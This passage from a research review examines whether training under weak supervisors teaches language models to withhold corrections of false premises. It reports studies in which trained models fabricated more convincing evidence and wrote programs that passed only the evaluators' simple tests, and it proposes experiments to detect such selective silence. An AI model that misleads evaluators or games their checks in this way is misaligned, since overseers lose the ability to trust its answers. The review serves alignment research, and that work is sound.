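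### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

Lang and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as detailed evidence that deceptive inflation happens in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between replies. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

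The researchers then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes and could run the code. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

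| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the story model's fabricated evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One program from the trained model passed only 27% of the full set of tests, against 58% for the earlier version, but it passed every test that the evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not getting lazier.

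The story results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the reward models were never given the stories, so they could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. Training also shortened the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna et al. reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

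Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer Llama model that could read long texts, and gave both the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed part of the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

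*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply that people with little time can't check long documents either, so a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in for them. That seems a fair description of a weak supervisor, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being trained. A model that has never seen the relevant passage has no correct answer to withhold, so learning to argue well may be the only way it can earn more reward.

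Neither team tested the combination that matters most here, in which the model has the whole story and the reward model doesn't. Both models lacked the text in the original setup and had it in the repaired one. The improvement to 72% therefore confirms the common expectation that an informed supervisor can train an informed model well.

The programming result has held up better under criticism. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was based on the easiest cases, much like the supervisor who tries only n = 0 to 9, and training produced more wrong programs that passed the evaluators' simple checks. When Wen and colleagues trained on real correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people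 far less often, which suggests that the incomplete reward caused the problem. However, the study used only one small model and ten evaluators, and it did not establish whether the model could have written the correct programs.

### Noise or a rule

The disagreement is over whether a supervisor's failures to notice false premises act as random noise in the grades or as a pattern the model can learn. The hopeful experiments give reasons to expect noise. A strong model knows the truth and finds its supervisor's errors hard to predict, so it learns to give true answers, because the truth explains the grades better than anything else it could easily learn. The human simulator argument depends on the assumption that "what this supervisor believes" explains the grades better still, and that a strong model can learn it.

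Whether a supervisor's errors act as noise depends on the student as well as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues used networks with fixed weights as supervisors, so in principle the errors were completely predictable. They acted partly as noise because the students had limited data and little prior knowledge of how small networks go wrong. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained only to match the labels would copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. The same supervisor could therefore leave one student truthful and make a more capable or longer-trained student selective.

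Human ignorance is probably easier to predict than a small network's errors, at least at the level of whole subjects. A model can learn that raters rarely catch false claims about case law without knowing much about any one rater. Twelve verdicts on former capitals were enough to change how Llama treated hundreds of similar questions. Within a subject, the misses may look much more random, because a rater may have read about one decision and not another, and the model can't tell which from the request.

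If so, a model would learn the average grade for each subject, and so be selective between subjects but not within them. The better it could predict which individual false premises a particular supervisor would miss, the closer it would come to the fully selective model. None of these studies measured how well a strong model can make that prediction.

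## Telling a withheld correction from missing knowledge

When a model answers a request without correcting its false premise, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model withheld a correction or believed the premise. To show that a trained model knew the premise was false, researchers need a second test of the same claim that gives the model less reason to withhold the correction.

### The suppression rate

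The simplest second test is to ask about the claim directly. The suppression rate combines the two results:

suppression rate = (premises the model corrects when asked directly but not in a task) / (premises it corrects when asked directly)

Suppose a model is asked, one at a time, whether the Court overruled each of 100 decisions, and it correctly says no for 80 of them. A user then asks it to explain the supposed overrulings, and the model writes explanations for 60 of those 80. Its suppression rate is 60/80, or 75%. The other 20 decisions don't count, because the model never showed that it knew the truth about them. A raw failure rate, such as the 26–42% of false claims that models left unchallenged in the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, combines withheld corrections with missing knowledge.

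*Knowing but Not Correcting* measured the suppression rate of eight models in early 2026. The study used 300 short requests, each with a different false premise, such as a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008. (The car reached customers in 2012.) The researchers sent each request alone, then inside up to ten longer prompts built from three parts: background, such as that the user was a graduate student; an output requirement, such as LaTeX or 50 words; and a scope instruction, such as to leave out extra explanations.

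DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the launch date when the request was made on its own. When the same request was part of a literature review, it described the car's public debut in 2008. An LLM judge, given a description of each error, labelled the replies. On a sample of 200, it agreed with human annotators 93.5% of the time about whether a reply corrected the error.

| Model | Corrected alone, of 300 | Of those, suppressed at least once | Suppression rate | Complied with a single task prompt |
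|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 289 | 259 | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 281 | 236 | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 240 | 199 | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 276 | 224 | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 289 | 137 | 47.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 291 | 134 | 46.0% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 297 | 92 | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 296 | 57 | 19.3% | 4.3% |

The suppression rates are high partly because a premise counted as suppressed if the model fully complied with any one of its task prompts, of which there were up to ten. A model that complied with 4% of prompts at random would comply at least once in ten tries for 34% of premises, which is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's suppression rate of 31%. The last column comes from a separate test of six models (where the Qwen model is listed only as "Qwen3.5") and gives the share of all 300 premises that a model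 fully complied with under one combined task prompt.

The choice of count also changes the ranking. GPT-5.1 has the highest suppression rate, but it complied with the single prompt half as often as DeepSeek-V3.2. Counting any failure in ten tests whether some ordinary wording will make the model withhold the correction. The single-prompt figure is closer to what a user would experience and more useful for studying the effects of training, because a rate near 90% has little room to rise.

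The study tests knowledge less strictly than a direct question would. The bare prompt is itself a request for content, so when a model goes along with a false premise, that premise drops out of the count even if the model knows the date. Gemini 3 Flash left 60 premises uncorrected at this stage, and the design can't show how many of those errors it would have recognized. This would be a serious problem for a model that weak supervisors had trained to answer every request literally, because it would correct very few bare requests and its suppression rate would depend on those few. A neutral question, such as when the Model S reached customers, would keep premises in the count when the model knows the facts but goes along with the bare request.

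The test can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks, because refusals and statements that a claim could not be verified counted as corrections. This matters most for invented product versions, where Qwen3.5-9B fully complied with 26 of 38 premises, compared with 24 of 85 for false attributions. A model can't know whether a version it has never come across exists. When a user treats the version as real, the model has some reason to think it appeared after training ended. Some of the apparent suppression may therefore be a reasonable change of mind.

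### How much of the silence is obedience

The scope instructions discouraged unsolicited comment, so a model that left out a correction was sometimes following instructions. In the separate test of six models, adding only a background sentence about what the user was working on raised full compliance by 0.4 percentage points on average. Each limit on the reply had a larger average effect when added alone, with increases of 3.3 points for a required format, 6.1 for a style directive, 8.9 for a length limit, and 10.1 for a mild scope instruction. All the parts together raised full compliance by 32.6 points.

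Obedience to the scope instruction can't fully explain the compliance, because some models complied without one. Given a 50-word limit and no scope instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 26.3% of the premises and GPT-5.1 with 10.3%. Lack of room doesn't explain it either, because Gemini 3 Flash complied with more of the premises under a 3,000-word limit (39.5%) than under a 50-word limit (29.3%). With no limit, it complied with 14.7%.

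Models also became less compliant when the instruction was bluntest. GPT-5.1 complied with 90% of the premises when told to state everything as fact without caveats, but with 38% when told to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise. The researchers suspect that the second wording triggers refusal habits from safety training. The study compared only finished models, so it can't link withheld corrections to how developers trained the models.

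Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, let three models reply freely to questions about the positions of four German parties before the 2024 European election. For each position they asked two direct questions, for example whether it is true that the far-right AfD favours permanent border controls within the EU, and whether it is true that it does not. They sampled three answers to each question, so a model could get from zero to six right. They then asked a loaded question, such as whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to these controls, which the party in fact supports.

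Asking in both directions matters because a model that always says yes will answer half of the direct questions correctly. GPT-4o was right on 89.5% of the questions whose answer was yes and 63.6% of those whose answer was no. Mistral-7B was right on 80.1% and 43.1%, respectively. A test with only the first kind of question would have overstated what both models knew, because their scores on those questions partly reflected a habit of agreeing.

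When GPT-4o answered all six direct questions correctly, it still rejected the false presupposition in all three replies to the loaded question only 53% of the time. In the other cases, at least one reply accepted the presupposition or was too vague to classify. After six correct answers, Mistral-7B most often accepted the presupposition all three times. These models date from 2024, but the result shows that models can fail to correct an error they know about even when nothing in the prompt discourages a correction.

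If a model has already corrected a false premise, that is another sign that it knows the premise is false. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models on 200 questions with false presuppositions from the Reddit collection CREPE, with the user pushing back for four more turns. They scored each model by the average turn at which it first failed to correct the user. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 3.21, and GPT-4o scored 2.92. These averages include conversations in which the model never corrected the error, but only those in which it did could show it later withholding a correction. Even in those, a model that gave in may have been persuaded, because the user repeated the claim more confidently and then offered personal observations in support.

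A model may also answer literally while only supposing that the premise is true, as when it calculates with a price the user has merely stipulated. One check is whether the reply asserts the premise. When Madiraju added invented facts to questions about a reading passage, some models wrote that the passage stated them, which conditional reasoning doesn't require. DeepSeek-V3.2's sentence about a debut in 2008 likewise presents the error as fact. A scorer could count replies that assert the premise separately from those that only reason from it.

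### Signs of the error inside the model

If a model had learned to give its supervisor's answer even to direct questions, it would seem ignorant in every test so far. This is a reason to look for knowledge in the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the prompt.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* tries to make this distinction for Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 false premises whose corrections the model had suppressed. For each premise, the paper compares the bare request, where the model corrected the error, with a task prompt that the model followed without correcting it. It concludes that the model registers the error in both cases but fails to act on it under the task prompt. The measurements support this conclusion less well than the paper suggests.

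The study first measured how the model encoded the false claim. At the words of the claim, the model's internal states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two prompts in every layer, where 1 means exactly the same direction. But the claim was worded identically in both prompts, so we would expect similar states whether or not the model recognized an error. A true claim, such as a launch in 2012, would probably give a similar figure, but the study did not test one.

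The second measurement was surprise, meaning how improbable the model rated the words of the claim. Across the 134 premises, surprise in the bare request and surprise in the task prompt correlated at 0.96. This too could arise without any recognition of error, because a sentence with rare names is hard to predict in any setting. The correlation could also be this high even if the task prompt lowered every premise's surprise by the same proportion. A better test would check whether surprise is higher for "2008" than for "2012" in the same sentence, and whether the difference is as large in the task prompt as in the bare request.

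The third measurement was attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. In early layers, after adjusting for length, the final position of the task prompt gave the false claim about 0.6 times as much attention as the final position of the bare request did. In later layers, it gave 2 to 2.3 times as much. If early attention reflects checking, the early-layer result is consistent with the model checking the claim less, which is different from finding it false and withholding the correction.

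The researchers also found that the states at the end of the two prompts moved apart in the middle layers, which they interpreted as the model settling on correction or compliance. However, they compared bare prompts that led to a correction with task prompts that led to compliance, so the separation may reflect the presence of the task rather than the decision. Qwen3.5-9B corrected 291 premises when they were presented alone and still corrected 157 of them when a task was included, so the researchers could have compared corrected and uncorrected task prompts.

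Researchers can make the missing comparison with true claims by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a premise is false, from a model's internal states. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, built one for Minerva-7B, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English text. They used 640 prompts about 64 facts, pairing each false premise with a true one that differed only in a name. On facts left out of its training, the probe was right 77% of the time at layer 10 of 32, compared with 50% for guessing. It also wrongly flagged 4 of 20 true premises as false in the main test.

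That main test combined each of 25 other facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, Minerva-7B accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood but then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four. The model could therefore supply many of the missing corrections when asked.

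A probe can detect information that a model contains but doesn't use in writing its reply. Davide and Collovà tested for this on 25 prompts where Minerva-7B gave the false answer while the right name ranked among the top ten candidates in its later layers. Removing the direction that the probe relied on changed only three replies and corrected none. Removing the direction for the false name corrected 11 of the 25. Removing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word or the true name, corrected none.

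They conclude that the truth signal the probe detects has no control over what the model says, but they removed the direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was down to about 61%. Removing a signal that a premise is false is also unlikely to make a model object to the premise, so strengthening the signal would have been a fairer test. The 11 recovered answers are better evidence of knowledge, much like the capitals that Llama named once researchers blocked "I don't know". However, a model that can't write one painter's name may simply give its second guess.

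### Steering the model towards a correction

Internal measurements can't show that a correction was available to the model, but changing the internal states and getting the correction out can come close. The main method in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Correction Direction Steering, starts from 30 further premises. For each one, the researchers recorded Qwen3.5-9B's internal state at the end of the bare request and at the end of the task prompt. They averaged the differences to get a single direction, d, scaled it to length 1, and added it at layer 11 each time the model produced a token:

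h′ = h + α × d

Here h is the internal state and α is the strength of the push, set to 10 for this model. With the push, the model corrected 78 of the 134 suppressed premises (58.2%). On a subset of 20 premises, it corrected 50% when pushed along the learned direction and 10% when pushed along a random direction of the same size. With only an added instruction to check facts, it corrected 20.5% of the full set.

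The added direction was the same for every prompt, so it could not have contained the fact that the Model S reached customers in 2012. If the steered model gives the right year, that information must already have been in the model. This is the study's strongest evidence that the model had corrections it was leaving out of its answers, but it has three weaknesses.

First, the count of 78 for Qwen3.5-9B includes replies that expressed doubt and then carried on as if the premise were true. A model can express doubt without knowing the right answer, and a steering direction that made it more hesitant about everything would also produce doubt. The benchmark contains no true premises, so it doesn't measure how often the steered model would have challenged those too.

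The 0% starting point also reflects how the researchers chose the 134 premises, all of which had gone uncorrected. When they tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same premises, corrections rose from 39.6% to 53.7% under a stricter count. That gain is much smaller, but the two results aren't directly comparable.

Finally, the steering reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%. The model may therefore object more often because it has become more sceptical rather than more honest.

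The study's second method, Dynamic Payload Amplification, finds the words that receive much more attention in late layers than in early ones, which are usually the false claim. It then adds their average internal state back in at the last layer, without using the fixed direction. It corrected 44 of the 134 premises. It did better on wrong details about real things (43.0%) than on invented events (14.5%), perhaps because the model has nothing stored that contradicts an invented event. MMLU-Pro accuracy rose to 86.7%, which is surprisingly high for a method that does nothing to improve reasoning. The scoring excluded replies that ran past the length limit, so the methods may have been scored on different sets of questions.

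In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) used stronger controls to study the related question of why models accept a wrong answer when a "verified source" endorses it. They fitted a direction to the effect of the endorsement and added it while the model answered trivia questions that mentioned no source. In four of five model families, this made the model switch to the wrong answer on 16–59% of the questions it had answered correctly. A direction fitted to shuffled labels had no effect.

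In the fifth family, Gemma-4, the direction tracked whether an endorsement was present but did not reliably control the answer. It changed 10.6% of answers in the best run and 1.7% when Kumar and Chopra repeated the run. A direction's correlation with silence therefore doesn't show that it causes the silence.

### Bringing the correction back by prompting or brief retraining

Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge by changing what the prompt implies is expected of the model. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested five models on 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name. The prompt asked for a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead, although the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests,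 Llama3-8B complied with 47, and Llama3-70B refused 21.

The researchers' evidence that the models knew better came from an earlier study of theirs, in which the same models matched brand and generic names almost perfectly. This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of the letters, but calculating a suppression rate would require both the name-matching result and the letter result for each drug. The premise is also less clearly false than a wrong launch date, because a manufacturing fault in the branded product could make switching sensible. The researchers themselves used real drug recalls as examples of valid requests.

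Most of the objections returned when the prompt both allowed the models to refuse and reminded them to recall how the two names were related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then each refused 47 of the 50 requests and identified the drugs as the same. This is good evidence that they already knew the names were equivalent if the reminder only asked for recall, as the study's methods section describes. But the discussion section refers to prompts that stated that the names were equivalent, which would have given the models the answer.

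The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of good refusals covering the original 50 drugs, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data.

| | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after | Llama3-8B, before | Llama3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused, of 100 | 12 | 100 | 30 | 99 |
| Refused with the correct reason | 5 | 79 | 0 | 70 |

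Brief retraining can reveal what a model already knows, because a few hundred examples can change its habits without teaching it facts missing from those examples. A correct reason for refusing is better evidence of this knowledge than the refusal itself, because a model can easily learn to refuse indiscriminately. After training, GPT-4o-mini also refused 5 of 20 valid requests, and Llama3-8B refused 8.

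Even correct reasons do not prove that the model knew the facts. Every pair in the cancer test was one drug under two names, so a model that had learned to say "these are the same drug" about any two names would have been right each time. Including pairs of different drugs would have exposed that habit. A more careful version would also retrain a model known to lack the relevant facts, to see how many apparently correct objections the training produces without that knowledge.

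When retraining fails to restore a correction, researchers could test the same facts on a copy of the model saved before it was trained on supervisors' grades. This would help show whether the model lost the knowledge or never had it.

### Reluctance, inattention and ignorance

A model may correct fewer false premises because it has become reluctant to object or because it has become worse at recognizing errors. Counting corrections can't show which has happened. The two differ on true premises, because a reluctant model challenges all premises less often, including true ones.

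Signal detection theory turns this into two measurements. It assumes that each premise gives the model some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average for false premises than for true ones, and that the model objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means a more reluctant model. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when models should act, gives the standard formulas:

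d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of false premises that the model challenges, and F is the share of true premises that it challenges. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64.

Suppose that before training, a model challenges 70% of false premises and 5% of true ones. Its sensitivity is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17, and its criterion is 0.56. After training, it challenges 29% of false premises. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

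| | False premises challenged | True premises challenged | d′ | c | Correct in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 94% |
| After: more reluctant to object | 29% | 0.3% | 2.19 | 1.65 | 94% |
| After: checks premises less often | 29% | 2.1% | 1.49 | 1.30 | 94% |
| After: recognizes fewer errors | 29% | 5% | 1.09 | 1.10 | 78% |

The reluctant model can still tell true premises from false ones as well as before, and only its threshold has moved. In the last row, the threshold has not moved relative to true premises, which is why the 5% is unchanged. The criterion c still rises because false premises now seem less suspicious to the model, which shifts the midpoint towards the true ones. So c is hard to interpret without knowing d′.

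In the third row, the model checks premises only about 41% as often as it did before, so both kinds of challenge fall by the same proportion. Its sensitivity within the task falls even though it has lost no knowledge. Weak supervisors could cause this drop in checking as well as reluctance to object, since a model that gets no reward for objecting gains little from looking for errors. The reduced early attention in Qwen3.5-9B is consistent with less checking.

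A forced choice can separate inattention from ignorance. The researcher asks the model which of two statements is true, for example that the Court overruled a decision or that it did not. The model has to consider the claim, and because it can't stay silent, its threshold for objecting doesn't matter. Under the theory's assumptions, the share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The last column of the table shows this share, calculated for the inattentive model from its sensitivity when it does check.

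*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) measured sensitivity in this way with 2,000 four-option trivia questions. It also compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the correct answer and to its own wrong answer. That comparison doesn't require a reply from the model, so a trained reluctance is less likely to affect the result.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well the theory describes language models by checking whether attempts to bias a model's judgments change its criterion but not its sensitivity (d′). In the 14 comparisons where neither condition was at an extreme, the criterion changed every time and sensitivity changed reliably in three. Over all 72 comparisons, sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, and in 28 the change was too large to attribute to chance. A drop in d′ of 0.1 or 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost any ability, but a drop from 2.17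 to 1.49 would be hard to dismiss.

The same calculation gives a d′ of only 0.47 for the Llama model in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions, so its objections are weak evidence that a premise is false. *Knowing but Not Correcting* does not allow a comparable calculation, even for its steering experiments, because computing d′ also requires results on true premises.

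Measuring reluctance also requires many true premises, because a reluctant model rarely challenges one. If it challenges 0.3% of them, a test with 300 true premises would produce about one unwarranted challenge and might well produce none, in which case d′ would have no finite value. With 1,000 true premises and three unwarranted challenges, uncertainty in that count alone means d′ could be between about 1.8 and 2.7.

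## An experiment that would trace the silence to the supervisor

A finished model's replies can show that it withheld a correction, but not why. It may have had the habit before anyone graded it, or learned it from training in which every premise was true. To find out whether a supervisor's ignorance caused the silence, researchers would have to train copies of one model under graders that differ only in what they know and the mistakes they make. No published study appears to have done this in full for false premises, though several have done parts of it.

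### Choosing the premises

The researchers would start with about a dozen kinds of request, such as explaining overruled decisions, proving claims about primes and describing product launches. Each false premise needs a true counterpart with the same wording, for example a decision that the Court did overrule, so that the wording doesn't reveal which premise is false. The 300 false premises in *Knowing but Not Correcting* cover 21 subject areas and would be a useful starting point, but someone would have to write the true counterparts.

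The researchers then ask the strong model about each claim directly, several times and in both directions, and keep the false premises that it rejects every time. They put the same questions to the supervisor and sort the premises into those it misses and those it catches. They repeat the questions because a supervisor who guesses will miss about half of the premises the first time and catch half of those the next time. The missed premises lead to penalties for correct challenges, and the researchers later use the caught ones to test whether the trained model still objects when its supervisor would agree.

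Experimenters also have to split the premises into training and test sets, keeping related ones in the same set. Yue and Vance found that 324 of their 750 PopQA test questions closely resembled a training question, so they checked any results this overlap might affect, both with and without those questions. Burns and colleagues avoided one form of the problem by putting examples that shared a question in the same set.

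The untrained model must also challenge a fair share of the premises inside tasks. If it challenges only 10% of them, a blind grader has few challenges to penalize, and the rate cannot fall much further.

### Four graders

The researchers train several copies of the strong model under each of four graders.

| Grader | What it receives | How it grades a correct challenge to a premise the supervisor misses |
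|---|---|---|
| Informed | The request, the reply and a note saying whether the premise is true | Accepts it |
| Blind | The request and the reply | Rejects it |
| Blind, but shown the evidence | The same, plus the record that settles the challenge, such as a citator entry | Accepts it, if the grader checks the record and doesn't mind the objection |
| Informed, with random rejections | The same as the informed grader | Accepts it, unless the request is in a randomly chosen set |

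All four graders should be the same model with the same instructions. Otherwise, a difference between the trained copies might come from the graders' skill or taste.

The random rejections control for strictness, as they did for Yue and Vance. Suppose that 1,000 training requests include 200 with false premises that the blind grader misses. The blind grader rejects correct challenges to all 200. The control grader rejects good replies to 200 requests chosen at random from the whole 1,000, so only about 40 of them are requests whose false premises the blind grader misses. It should reject every good reply to a chosen request, because the blind grader also repeats its mistake each time. It should also accept about as many bad replies as the blind grader does, again at random. The researchers should match the graders' numbers of mistaken rejections and acceptances on the untrained model's replies,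 because once a model has stopped challenging premises, the blind grader has no challenges to reject.

A grader that knows the correct answers can still do harm if its pass mark is too high. Yue and Vance gave their Qwen judge the reference answers but kept it so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Llama copies trained by that judge still refused questions about roughly 73% of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 98% when the judge had no references. Comparing an informed grader with a blind one can therefore mislead if one is also stricter.

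The grader that sees evidence must also see it for unwarranted challenges, where the record shows that the premise is true. If only correct challenges came with records, the grader could accept any reply that had a record without reading the record. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a reason to test whether the grader reads them. A critic's comments improved the judges' verdicts only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the comments as claims to check. In the other two pairings, judges checked the answer much less often after seeing a critic's comments, and treated the comments as testimony to summarize. The researchers could include some records that don't support the challenge and count how often the grader accepts the challenge anyway.

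### What the comparisons rule out

After training, the researchers give every copy new false premises of the trained kinds, false premises of kinds absent from training, and false premises that the supervisor can detect. They also repeat the training premises and include a large set of true premises, so that they can use signal detection to separate reluctance from poorer recognition of errors. Finally, they retest each copy's knowledge of every false premise.

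| Explanation for fewer challenges | What the results would show |
|---|---|
| Training erased the knowledge | The blind grader's copy also fails direct questions about the same claims |
| Any equally strict grader would have had this effect | The copy trained with random rejections challenges as few false premises as the blind grader's copy |
| The copy memorized individual grades | It stops challenging the training premises but still challenges new ones of the same kind |
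| The copy answers everything literally | It also stops challenging premises that the supervisor would catch |
| The copy is silent only where the supervisor is blind | It stops challenging new premises that the supervisor would miss and keeps challenging those it would catch |
| The grader dislikes objections even when it can see they are right | The copy whose grader saw the evidence is nearly as silent as the blind grader's copy |

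The last row assumes that the grader checked the records. If it ignored them, a copy's silence would not indicate whether the grader penalizes objections.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) proposes a similar way to detect selective behaviour. It divides test cases by what the strong model and the weak supervisor each know, then checks whether failures occur where the strong model knows the answer and the supervisor does not. This test is harder to interpret for false premises, because the claims a supervisor misses are usually more obscure than the ones it catches. A model that had only become less likely to challenge obscure claims would therefore look selective too.

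An experiment could train two copies of the model, one with a grader that lacks information about court decisions and the other with a grader that lacks information about product launches. If each copy stops challenging false premises on the subject its grader knows nothing about, the obscurity of the claims can't explain the difference, because both copies face the same claims. Yue and Vance made a similar comparison between judges. In 43 of 44 pairs, when one judge rejected right answers that the other accepted, models trained by the first refused more answers of that sort on new questions.

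A literal answer has no fixed phrase that can be blocked the way Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", so the final knowledge test should be a forced choice in new wording. If a copy fails the test, retraining it briefly could help show whether it has lost the knowledge or its habit of agreement has spread to direct questions.

### An invented result

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the test has 300 new false premises of the kinds used in training, and that the untrained model rejects all of them when asked directly, but the supervisor misses them all.

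| Copy of the model | False premises challenged, of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 210 | 70% |
| Informed grader | 240 | 80% |
| Informed grader with random rejections | 195 | 65% |
| Blind grader | 87 | 29% |

The total difference from informed grading is 51 points (80 − 29). Random rejections account for 15 of those points (80 − 65), which any equally strict grader might have caused. The remaining 36 points (65 − 29) are the effect of patterned blindness, which places the errors on the premises that the supervisor can't see through.

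The blind grader's copy objects at a rate 41 points below the untrained model's. That difference is useful to a developer measuring how much worse the model became, but it doesn't isolate the grader's effect. Training can change how often a model objects even when every grade is right, as Shi and colleagues found with mathematics problems. In this example, informed training raised the rate by 10 points, so the before-and-after comparison understates the blind grader's effect.

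If the copy whose grader saw the evidence challenged 201 premises, or 67%, showing the grader the evidence would have recovered 38 of the 51 points, and most of the penalty would have come from the grader's ignorance. A result near 29% would point to the grader's dislike of objections, provided the grader had checked the records.

Suppose the knowledge test shows that the blind grader's copy has lost the knowledge it needs to challenge nine of the 300 premises, or 3%, while the other copies have lost none. Even if it would have challenged all nine with that knowledge, the loss explains only nine of the 108 premises that separate it from the random-rejection copy. Patterned blindness then causes at least 99 more withheld corrections, or 33 points instead of 36, and the whole difference is at least 48 points instead of 51. A 30% loss would change the conclusion, because it could explain 90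 of the 108 premises and leave only 6 points that must be due to withheld corrections.

Keeping all 300 premises and reporting the range keeps this row comparable with the others. Dropping the nine premises would give 87 of 291, or 30%, but the premises a model forgets may be ones it was already less likely to challenge, in which case the remaining 291 would not match the 300 in the other rows.

### Parts of the experiment that researchers have run

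Yue and Vance came closest to this experiment. They used an answer key, judges with and without references, random rejections and a final knowledge test, but their models answered short factual questions, and the graders penalized answers rather than premise challenges.

They also copied one judge's rejections onto a fixed list, then made a scrambled version with the same number of rejections on randomly chosen questions. Llama models trained on the faithful copy refused 96% of the former-state capitals they had known and 5% of the present-day ones. With the scrambled copy, they refused 95% and 60%. Results for former states alone would have suggested that the pattern of errors made no difference, because the judge rejected so many answers that even random rejections fell on most of the former-state ones. A matched control therefore works only if the blind grader's errors are rare enough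 that most challenges are still rewarded when those errors are spread out. It should also include results for kinds of premise that the blind grader treats correctly.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows why the informed grader is needed. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics with judges that had no reference answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, but neither model's accuracy on new problems rose detectably. When Wang rewarded truly correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with correct grades. Without that control, Wang could easily have blamed the judges for the smaller model's result, which reflected a limit of the short training run.

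Wen and colleagues also trained with a flawed reward and with true correctness, but had no control with random errors. With the correct reward, accuracy rose while human evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer who judged the copies in the four-grader experiment by supervisors' approval might likewise prefer the copy trained by the blind grader.

### Making a supervisor weak

The simplest weak supervisor is a smaller model, but a grader's size is a poor guide to what it will miss. In Wang's experiment, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained the same small model. Late in training, the Qwen judge accepted 47% of the model's wrong answers, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%. Another judge had less than half the parameters of the model it graded but solved 58.5% of the test problems to the model's 61%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*,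 one judge solved 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles and the model it judged solved 62.5%. Another pair was much closer on programming problems, at 59% and 68%. Researchers therefore need to measure the gap between supervisor and model on the premises they plan to use.

A smaller model also differs from a larger one in how it reads, reasons and follows instructions. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with simulated users, which are models that play the user in training conversations. When the researchers changed the size of the simulated user, the models being trained at first did best with the user they had trained with, but the order reversed after more training. The researchers then used a cleaner method. They replaced some of the user's sentences with a marker meaning "inaudible" and kept the user's knowledge, goals and task the same.

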